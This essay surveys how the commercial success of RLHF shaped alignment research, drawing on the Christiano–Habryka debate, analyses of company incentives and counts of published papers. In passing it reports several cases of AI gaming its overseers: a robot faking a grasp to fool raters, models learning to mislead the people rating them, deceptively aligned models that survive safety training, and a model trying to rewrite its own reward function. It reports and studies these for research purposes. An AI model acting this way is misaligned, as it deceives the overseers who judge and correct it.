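# How the commercial success of RLHF changed what alignment researchers work on, and where

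## How a safety technique became a product technique

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed its modern form in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and video games. By 2023 it was the main way of preparing a large language model for release. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat all relied on it.

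The developers of RLHF regarded it as alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than those who check them. The disagreement starts with the last part of that definition, because a technique can make a chatbot follow instructions well without showing how anyone would supervise a system whose work nobody can check. Critics argue that commercial success pulled the field towards better chatbots and away from that harder problem. Defenders answer that the same success gave alignment researchers influence, money and access to the strongest models.

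### How RLHF works

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model continues text well but answers requests unreliably. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the first RLHF product, gave the example that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how a random web page would continue. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training", which includes RLHF.

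Post-training usually begins with demonstrations. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. RLHF itself comes next and has three steps.

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one or ranks them all.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, trains on these choices until it can predict them. It gives every answer a score.
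3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The link between scores and choices in step 2 is a simple formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

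Equal scores mean even odds, and if A leads by two points, it should win about 88% of the time. Chess ratings use the same idea. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Step 3 needs a brake. The reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, and its scores are worth little for text unlike anything the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty as the model drifts from its starting point:

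$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to y given x, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

RLHF is a form of behavioural training, which means it changes what a model does by rewarding or correcting its outputs. It does not involve examining the model's internal workings or proving anything about them.

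### Why alignment researchers wanted it

RLHF addresses the problem that many goals are hard to write down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrated this with an imaginary cleaning robot that might switch off its own vision if its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess. The paper also described the problem of "scalable oversight", where the designers may be able to judge the robot's behaviour correctly but lack the resources to do so often.

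Two of those authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then worked on a method that bears on both difficulties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it or define it in code. The researchers hid the true score from the learning system in eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and had people compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true score. The Atari results were less consistent, even with 5,500 comparisons, and on one game the system never got past the first level.

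The more telling test was a task with no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip. Cost had been the practical objection to human feedback, but it was small in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

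Both companies presented this as safety work. OpenAI called it representative of its safety team's work, and DeepMind (2017) announced it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety.

The researchers also knew early on where the method would fail. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. OpenAI fixed the fault by adding lines to the image that made depth visible, which was possible because the researchers could see the trick for themselves. Nobody can count on seeing such tricks when a system is more capable than its raters. Casper and colleagues later classed the difficulty as fundamental, meaning that no improvement within RLHF would fully remove it, because people judge hard tasks badly and a model trained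 on their approval gains from misleading them. Christiano wanted a working version of the simple method as a base for research on those harder cases.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al.) brought RLHF to language, applying it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their count roughly measures its size.) For continuing a text in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model 86% of the time. Summarising went worse. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred these copies to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that raters checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. They still called the line of work important "both from a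 capability and safety perspective", so they had publicly recognised both uses before the method reached OpenAI's customers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed much of this by training and monitoring their raters more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage of feedback came from the tuned models' longer summaries; for a larger model in the same study, length explained about a third of the gap. The researchers also tested the effect of optimizing too strongly for the reward model's scores. Summaries improved at first, then got worse, until the scores were inversely related to people's preferences. As a next step, the researchers proposed tasks where people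 cannot easily judge the output.

The next large step was aimed at customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs, and took most of the prompts from users of OpenAI's API, which developers pay to use its models. Raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

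The famous comparison is slightly misleading as a measure of RLHF, because the small model had also trained on human demonstrations and GPT-3 had not. In a fairer comparison, against a model trained on the demonstrations alone, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. That is still a large gain, and it took relatively little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

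InstructGPT's safety results were mixed. It made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% versus 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, no fewer without that instruction, and far more when instructed to be toxic. It did not improve on measures of social bias. These results are roughly what one would expect from a model that had become better at following instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues listed its obedience to harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. They also acknowledged that work on current models does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman models, but they thought the practical feedback was worth that drawback.

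In January 2022, after more than a year in beta, InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) described this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. In November, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free. It had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, adding conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). The company warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, in part because the reinforcement learning stage had no source of truth, only the trainers' preferences. The trainers' preference for longer answers also made ChatGPT wordy.

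Developers have since added AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater and compares outputs, often against written principles. They have also added rewards from programs that run the model's code against tests or check its answers to math problems against known solutions.

### Four claims, and what to compare them with

Critics make three claims about how this success affected alignment research, and defenders make a fourth. All four could be true at once. Each is a causal claim, so it depends on what would have happened if RLHF had not succeeded commercially.

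A reasonable version of that alternative is a world where companies still sell chatbots, perhaps later or somewhat worse ones, and tune them by methods that owe less to alignment researchers. Someone would very probably have tried RLHF on a large language model anyway. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that another group was training summarisers on human judgements at the same time as they were. Companies could probably also have made useful chatbots without RLHF, for example by training models only on demonstrations. Two other projects, FLAN and T0, had already taught models to follow instructions by training them on existing language datasets rewritten as instructions, without preference comparisons. These datasets were weaker substitutes for the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent.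 When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on them, the FLAN version won only about 30% of comparisons against their demonstration-trained model, and the T0 version about 27%.

Critics claim that RLHF drew alignment researchers into product-adjacent work, meaning research whose results go into a company's current or next product within months. InstructGPT is a clear case. It was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, it was trained on customers' prompts, and the effort to put the method into production grew into a separate team. But a headcount showing more alignment researchers in such work would not prove that RLHF drew them there. Some might have taken product jobs anyway as AI companies grew, and others might never have entered the field without RLHF. Supporting the claim requires evidence of what these researchers would otherwise have done.

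A related claim is that alignment research narrowed to behavioural training. Ouyang and colleagues described earlier alignment research as rather abstract, consisting largely of theory and small artificial test problems, and they considered the move to models in daily use to be progress. Any estimate of RLHF's effect has to account for the researchers whom capable language models would have attracted however companies tuned them. Growth can also be mistaken for displacement. If behavioural training brought in new researchers while everyone else carried on as before, other subjects would make up a smaller share of the field even though the amount of work on them hadn't fallen.

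Critics say that RLHF let companies count product tuning as safety spending. They could do so because the same training run that made InstructGPT more pleasant to use also made it more truthful. If a company would have paid for the tuning anyway because customers prefer the result, the label inflates reported safety spending without reducing funding for other safety research. But if the label also satisfied people who would otherwise have pressed for research with no product use, that research lost funding. Only the second case would harm alignment research, and establishing it requires knowing what the company would have funded without RLHF.

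The defenders' claim that alignment researchers gained influence, funding and access to the strongest models faces the same test. Public alarm at rapidly improving AI might have brought these researchers money and an audience even if their work had had no commercial success, and those employed by AI companies could have had access to the models simply as staff. To support the claim, defenders would need an example of a decision, grant or permission that alignment researchers got because their technique had proved useful, and that equally able colleagues without such a technique did not get.

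## The arguments from incentives

Much of the dispute over RLHF has relied on arguments about companies' and researchers' incentives. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, disagreed with him at length, and their exchange covered most of these arguments.

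### Basic methods before harder problems

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their expected consequences, perhaps with AI help, and train it towards the actions they judged well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, and possibly to fail altogether, because people judge consequences badly and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But many of the fixes he had in mind also involved learning from expensive human judgements, so nobody could build them until such learning worked.

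He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought the method was impractical and so had little interest in the deeper ways it might fail. He argued that alignment researchers should therefore solve basic problems first. It is hard to interest anyone in a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, especially while existing models fail in mundane, unrelated ways. Researchers also learn more by building and studying a system than by arguing about how it would fail. In his view, a lot of earlier alignment research was necessary only if human feedback turned out to be prohibitively expensive, so trying it was a way to find out which of that research still mattered.

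Some more ambitious proposals reuse parts of RLHF. In debate, two copies of an AI system argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants trained with human feedback help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone. RLHF also gives researchers a realistic baseline that a new alignment method should at least beat.

Critics replied that the failures of weak systems may teach little about the failures of strong ones. If developers penalised a chatbot of 2022 for misleading customers about a product, it would probably become more honest. A system that understood its situation and had its own aims might instead learn to hide its intentions from the people checking it. Christiano responded by proposing to create the dangerous case deliberately on a small scale, by training a weak model under an even weaker overseer and watching whether it behaves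 well until it can overpower that overseer. He thought most machine learning researchers would find such a demonstration extremely compelling. That seems plausible, but such experiments are very different from the work that made RLHF commercially valuable.

Christiano himself raised perhaps the most damaging point about timing, which is that most of the follow-up work to RLHF did poorly on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he was off by about a factor of 100. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suit small models. The follow-up work may still have needed the basic method first, but the delay weakens the case for alignment researchers having sped up its development.

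### The need for engineers

Christiano also argued that putting ideas into practice builds a skill the field will need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers get complicated things working by taking small steps. He thought that if alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution would make AI useful, they might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to implement any solution they found.

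This is a good argument for having some engineers in the field, but a much weaker one for adding a fiftieth person to tune a chatbot. It also doesn't favor RLHF in particular, because people can learn to work with large models by attacking them or studying their internals.

Christiano conceded much of this. He denied that progress in RLHF automatically meant progress in alignment, and said that researchers should justify a project by showing that it helps with an important failure. He favored work on getting correct answers from models where overseers can't easily judge the result, and on preventing failures too rare to show up in the training data. Another defender of the early research thought that safety researchers should by then spend little further time on refinements such as using fewer comparisons, and reported that alignment practitioners largely agreed. The two sides therefore disagreed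 more about the work of 2017–2020 than about what to do next.

### Did RLHF remove a commercial bottleneck?

The most heated part of the exchange was about money. Christiano wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue, because training on demonstrations worked nearly as well and developers had other makeshift ways of fixing obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but he also thought it increasingly certain that someone else would have developed it by then.

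Habryka found this very hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 in little besides RLHF. He argued that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers couldn't control them finely enough to stop them saying controversial things, and that RLHF had solved this. He didn't see anyone else about to solve it. The only other company he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which he thought hardly counted because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano was inclined to accept that figure once it was clear that Habryka meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion.

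Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. ChatGPT was also much easier for the public to access, and most people hadn't realised how good language models already were. He thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

The best direct evidence is InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a model trained on demonstrations alone. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that demonstrations work "nearly as well", but it doesn't establish that a commercial product required RLHF. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests. A chatbot can handle those well and still embarrass the company that runs it when people try to provoke it, and RLHF's commercial value may lie largely in preventing that.

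Habryka saw Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, as an example. In February 2023 it behaved so badly that he considered it economically unviable, and he believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka's belief about the training came from another commentator's guess, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

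They also disagreed about who would have developed RLHF otherwise. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have held back if alignment researchers had argued forcefully that the work would speed up commercialisation. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no such connections. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have held back, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

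One critic argued that if RLHF was bound to arrive anyway, so were its benefits, and concluded that Christiano's work was at best neutral. Christiano replied that nearly all research matters by making things happen sooner. He guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka was more worried about the number of companies joining the race, especially Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the labs then in the lead.

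Christiano also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He argued that people would underestimate AI for longer, which would make change more abrupt. He compared the idea to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that the public would resent taxes more.

If Habryka is right, RLHF caused a good part of the boom, and of whatever the boom did to alignment research. If Christiano is right, a similar boom would have come at nearly the same time even without RLHF, and alignment researchers would have faced much the same pull towards language models and the companies that build them. But if RLHF added little commercial value, as Christiano's position implies, its other defenders will find it harder to argue that alignment researchers gained influence and funding because it sold products.

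### Hidden problems and a diluted consensus

Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to stop doing things that look bad but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Any company can then remove the obvious failures without fixing their cause, so people see fewer of the failures that might have alarmed them into looking deeper.

Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a weak overseer whose judgements a stronger overseer can check. He thought RLHF makes it easier to produce the failures most worth studying, those where a model misleads or overpowers the people rating it. He considered it unreasonably optimistic to hope that ugly failures would force companies into deeper fixes. He expected companies to try many other hacks first and, if none worked, to turn to RLHF, which was getting easier.

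His last answer is persuasive only to the extent that the other hacks work. If they work about as well as RLHF, companies would have hidden the same symptoms without it. If they work much worse, as Habryka believed, a world without RLHF would have had more public failures for longer. Even then, those failures might not have led companies to pay for fundamental research, and nobody in the exchange gave an example of failures having that effect.

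A separate charge was that training on human judgements cannot work for very capable systems, and that alignment researchers who pursue it obscure this and weaken what should be a firm consensus. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if its premise were true, mainly because most of the benefits he claimed would then not exist, but he disputed the premise. He said almost all the arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and it isn't clear how far beyond. He considered it an open empirical question whether models would become deceptively aligned, behaving well in training in order to pursue other aims later, even when developers take simple precautions. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but could not justify 90% confidence over 50%.

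Incentives affect who defines the consensus on behavioural training, although they can't settle whether it is worth pursuing. Companies hire people who think it is, and those people make up a growing part of the field. If most alignment researchers favoured behavioural training, that would therefore be weaker evidence for it than it looks.

### Leaving the work to product teams

Some critics were happy for RLHF to exist and objected only to alignment researchers spending their time on it. They argued that AI companies would train their systems to behave as the companies wanted, since their products would embarrass them otherwise. Because there were few safety researchers, the critics wanted them to leave RLHF to product teams and work on the problems it would not solve.

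The division-of-labour argument is in some tension with Habryka's. It assumes that product teams would have produced RLHF eventually, whereas he thought it would have come much later without alignment researchers. A critic can make both arguments, but strengthening one weakens the other. The longer product teams would have taken, the more the alignment researchers sped up commercial AI, and the less they duplicated work that others were about to do. If product teams were only months behind, the alignment researchers' work was largely redundant and did little harm.

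Defenders replied that a safety researcher will try things a product team won't. Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit, tried to make a model almost never write a continuation in which someone gets hurt, aiming for a failure rate far lower than a commercial writing tool would need. Defenders also argued that if safety researchers write the first papers on a method, other developers who run into its failures will find a literature on them and may ask those researchers for advice. One sceptic said that this made a lot of sense but worried that the effect might be too small to justify the effort. Christiano thought the plan had worked reasonably well. He believed that companies had adopted RLHF sooner than they otherwise would have, and that many people inside them now understood the remaining problems better.

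*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* extends the division-of-labour argument to methods meant to go beyond RLHF. Its author thinks developers should concentrate on making AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel able to judge, rather than aim to build an "AI CEO" that takes decisions no human could check. On that view, scalable oversight is mostly capabilities research, because its purpose is to train systems for the harder tasks. The usual defence of doing such research is that someone else will do it anyway. The author accepts that this can justify the work but urges extreme caution, because at certain tipping points one researcher's refusal would affect what the whole field considers acceptable.

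One commenter argued that as models become more competent, finding ways to train them beyond human level will become the main job of capabilities researchers, and that no profit-maximising company will neglect it. Yet the commenter said that the alignment teams with enough computing power were mostly working on this problem.

The reply in defence of scalable oversight was that the danger comes from building systems smart enough to be an AI CEO, whether or not anyone employs them as one, and that companies will keep building them. If developers can train such systems only on measurable results in the outside world, the systems will learn to produce those results by manipulation. On this view, someone who objects to AI doing work that people can't evaluate should object to larger models, not to the methods for supervising them. The original author thought the two objections were compatible,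 and proposed a modest use for scalable oversight in which unaided people and people with AI help each judge a system, and developers deploy it only if both groups approve.

Companies would probably do more of this work unprompted for failures that raters or customers would notice. If a rater misses a bug in a model's code, the customer will run into it later, so a company has good reason to help its raters find bugs. It has less reason to look for a failure that neither raters nor customers would notice.

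### What companies would pay for

Christiano had already argued about company spending with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, in a written discussion on 11 December 2022. Christiano expected AI companies to put 5% to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1% to 5%. Alfour also thought the money would be hard to turn into useful research, because funders can't tell good alignment work from bad, and outsiders can't easily tell alignment spending from spending to save face after a small accident.

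Christiano predicted that he and Alfour would look at the same budget and disagree about which spending counted as alignment work. For instance, he counted using AI assistants to help people supervise AI, and suspected that Alfour would not. Alfour agreed that this was the real difficulty and concluded that total spending was a poor measure.

This stemmed from a disagreement about whether researchers can tell if they are making progress. Alfour thought the central concepts of alignment are too abstract for that. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, in small experiments with clear measurements. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that they could study deceptive alignment the same way, if it turns out to be a problem. If Alfour is right, a field that rewards measurable results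 will drift away from its hardest problems and toward work like RLHF, which is among the most measurable alignment research because it produces win rates and reward scores.

Alfour worried most that AI systems would become parts of larger systems, made up of models, tools and stored information, that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF would not help with this, but said that adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) and interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from the computations inside it) would not help either. He thought well-aligned AI systems would be better able than people to deal with the problem when it came. Most critics of RLHF would consider it an improvement if researchers moved from RLHF to interpretability, but this would do little to reassure someone who shares Alfour's worry.

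### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research and applies them to each branch of the field.

Reputation matters because a company known for safety can probably attract customers and skilled staff more easily, and would lose both after a serious incident. Regulation matters when a company needs research to comply with current or expected rules. Usefulness is the benefit to the product itself, and Delaney and colleagues gave the example of RLHF, a safety technique that also made AI systems more helpful. They left out the values of founders and staff because it was unclear how those would affect the choice between research topics, and because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow.

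RLHF does well on all three counts, and debate does much worse despite belonging to the same family of methods. A third line of research, "model organisms of misalignment", has almost no commercial value. Researchers build a simple model with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to test whether safety techniques remove it, much as biologists experiment on mice.

| | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
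|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer outputs that the law may prohibit, such as hate speech | Large and quick |
| Debate | Little, because it is not ready for current products | No specific benefit identified | Possible, but years away |
| Model organisms | Little, and news of a deliberately deceptive model could alarm people | May encourage new rules and increase legal liability | Little beyond the trait under study |

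Legal liability can give a company a reason to avoid safety research altogether. If its own experiments show that its products might be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep investing in human feedback, already the largest category among the papers they sorted, but to favour nearly ready methods over speculative ones like debate. They did not expect incentives to shift much towards model organisms or "safety by design", which means replacing today's AI methods with ones whose safety is easier to prove. They expected more work on honesty, since customers want accurate answers, and on power-seeking if models started to show it.

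The same reasoning leads to two more predictions. A company has a motive to keep product-relevant findings from its competitors, so its published research may understate how much of its safety work is closely related to its products. A neglected subject can also become commercially attractive even if nobody changes their mind about its importance. For example, research on debate would appeal more to a company whose customers had begun paying for work they could not check.

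The framework has trouble explaining Anthropic's research. Delaney and colleagues credited the company's researchers with pioneering model organisms, the work that the three incentives favour least. Anthropic also produced most of the papers on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain this better than commercial incentives do. The amount of interpretability research a company does also cannot test whether the prospect of regulation shapes its work, because that incentive could explain either more research or less. A company might avoid interpretability for fear of encouraging rules that require AI decisions to be explainable, or invest in it to get ahead of competitors before such rules arrive.

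Even where the incentives are clear, they concern the mix of research inside companies. Delaney and colleagues wanted to show governments, philanthropists and academics which subjects companies would neglect, so that outside money could go to those subjects. To the extent that outside funders do this, the field as a whole will change less than the companies do.

### Count, share and counterfactual

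A change in the mix of alignment research is a poor guide to what the field has lost. Suppose the field starts with 300 people, 60 of whom do work with no product value, and then a commercial boom begins.

| | All researchers | On work with no product value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| After the boom | 600 | 65 | 11% |
| Same later date, had there been no boom | 400 | 80 | 20% |

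In this example, the number of people on such work rose by five while their share of the field fell by almost half, so a defender and a critic can each cite a true figure. A critic who argues that 55 researchers are missing, because 20% of 600 is 120, assumes that the field would have doubled without the boom. The real loss is 15 people, the difference between 80 and 65.

This could have happened even if all of the original 60 had stayed in their jobs. The boom brought in 300 newcomers, five of whom chose work with no product value. The slower growth would have brought in 100, and 20 of them would have chosen such work. Tracing the careers of the original 60 would therefore not reveal the loss.

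The result depends heavily on the bottom row, which nobody can observe. If the share would have stayed at 20%, the break-even point is a field of 325 people. The boom reduced the amount of work with no product value only if the field would have grown beyond that without it.

RLHF may also account for only part of the 15, because its effect should be measured against a boom in chatbots tuned by other methods. If that boom would have left 68 people on work with no product value, then the field lost three of the 15 because of RLHF's own success and the other 12 because of the commercial arrival of language models.

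The number of researchers is also an imperfect measure of how much research gets done. If the boom gave the remaining 65 researchers better models and more computing power, and each got about 23% more done as a result, they would produce as much as the 80 would have.

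## What the published papers show

Published papers offer a rough test of the claim that alignment research narrowed to behavioural training, and they support part of it. From 2022 to mid-2024, the leading AI companies published most of their safety research on four subjects, of which human feedback was the largest. But interpretability was a clear second, and by 2025 the wider field was publishing steadily on subjects the companies had barely touched. Whether the field as a whole narrowed is much less certain, because the best count that spans RLHF's commercial success puts product tuning and research on deceptive AI in the same category.

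### Eighty papers from three companies

Besides analysing incentives, Delaney and colleagues counted the papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They searched the websites by hand and wrote a program to find preprints (papers posted before peer review) with safety-related words in their titles. They found 80 papers and sorted each into the best-fitting of 11 categories.

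| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
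| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | 0% |

The top four subjects account for 69 of the 80 papers (86%), so the companies' published research was concentrated, though it is less clear that the focus was on tuning products.

Delaney and colleagues defined "enhancing human feedback" as finding better ways to use human preferences where people might struggle to judge a model's output. This is close to a definition of scalable oversight, although the name suggests RLHF. The category includes debate, AI feedback, and experiments in which a weak model supervises a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. It also includes iterated amplification, where a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, a new system learns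 to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Some of this work, such as AI feedback, reached products quickly, while some, such as debate, was years away from any product.

Delaney and colleagues did not divide the 31 papers into product tuning and scalable oversight with no immediate use. If half were scalable oversight of that kind, product tuning would make up about 19% of the total, less than interpretability. The 39% is therefore a poor measure of product-adjacent work. It is a better measure of behavioural training, because debate and AI feedback also work by rewarding a model's outputs. Counting all the robustness papers as behavioural training too would bring the share to about half.

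Readers found other problems with the count. One who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research estimated that the list left out about half of it. The same reader thought the human feedback category included almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. The researchers replied that neither of their searches had found the missing papers, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. They had also counted Anthropic's short interpretability updates as papers because Anthropic called them papers on its website, which probably inflates Anthropic's count.

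These omissions have a limited effect on the comparison. Delaney and colleagues attributed 12 interpretability papers to Anthropic, which leaves at most seven for the other two companies. (They gave the category's total as 17 in one place and 19 elsewhere. The 17 may be left over from the first version, which omitted some relevant papers because of a coding error that they corrected in September 2024.) Suppose all seven came from Google DeepMind and the search missed another seven. Interpretability would then rise from 24% to 30%, and human feedback would fall from 39% to 36%. Human feedback would still be ahead, but so narrowly that defining it more strictly could reverse the order.

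The zeros are weaker evidence of neglect than they appear. Google DeepMind has a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and its researchers helped build Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for testing whether AI systems cooperate. The search missed such papers because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to them, or a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. Control was a new approach, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper that explicitly took it, which did not come from the three companies.

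In the only paper on model organisms, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. The count may be low because each paper went into only one category. Another experiment, in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, overlapped with model organisms, but Delaney and colleagues discussed it under power-seeking.

A bigger limitation is that the count starts in January 2022, the month InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API. The count can show that company research was concentrated, but not that it had narrowed, because there is no earlier baseline to compare it with.

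### Two baselines from before ChatGPT

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups the world's scientific papers by their citations of one another. They searched for groups in which at least 5% of papers contained safety-related keywords, then read samples of titles and abstracts to discard the irrelevant groups. That left eight groups containing 15,197 papers, in three subjects they had chosen beforehand: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, which includes RLHF, a system learns what its objective should be.

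The two studies become roughly comparable if one takes only the same three subjects from the company count.

| | Worldwide, before ChatGPT (Toner and Acharya) | Three companies, 2022–24 (Delaney and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 40% | 17% |
| Interpretability | 33% | 32% |
| Reward learning or human feedback | 27% | 52% |

In this comparison, the share of papers on human feedback grew a great deal, the share on interpretability did not fall, and the share on robustness did. Most of the robustness research in the earlier sample was about adversarial examples, such as photographs altered so slightly that people see no difference but an image classifier mistakes a school bus for an ostrich. Few critics of RLHF had that research in mind when they complained of neglect.

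The comparison is still rough because one column covers universities and companies around the world, while the other covers three companies that may have favoured human feedback well before 2022. Delaney and colleagues also thought robustness research was especially likely to go unpublished, since it could help attackers.

The reward learning papers in the older sample also differed in subject, with most about robots that learn from human demonstrations. The three most cited dated from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Toner and Acharya found that reward learning fit less well with AI safety than the other two research areas, because much of the research had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. A large literature on learning from people existed before RLHF made money, and much of it had little to do with alignment.

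Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, studied writing from a community closer to the one the critics have in mind. They collected 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where alignment researchers publish informal work. They gathered the forum posts in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. A language model converted the title and opening of each article into a list of numbers, so that articles on similar subjects had similar numbers. An algorithm used these numbers to sort the articles into five groups. The researchers looked at who wrote most in each group before naming it.

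| Group | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (basic concepts and formal theory) | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment (understanding and learning human preferences) | 670 | 21% |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 | 19% |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | 18% |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% |

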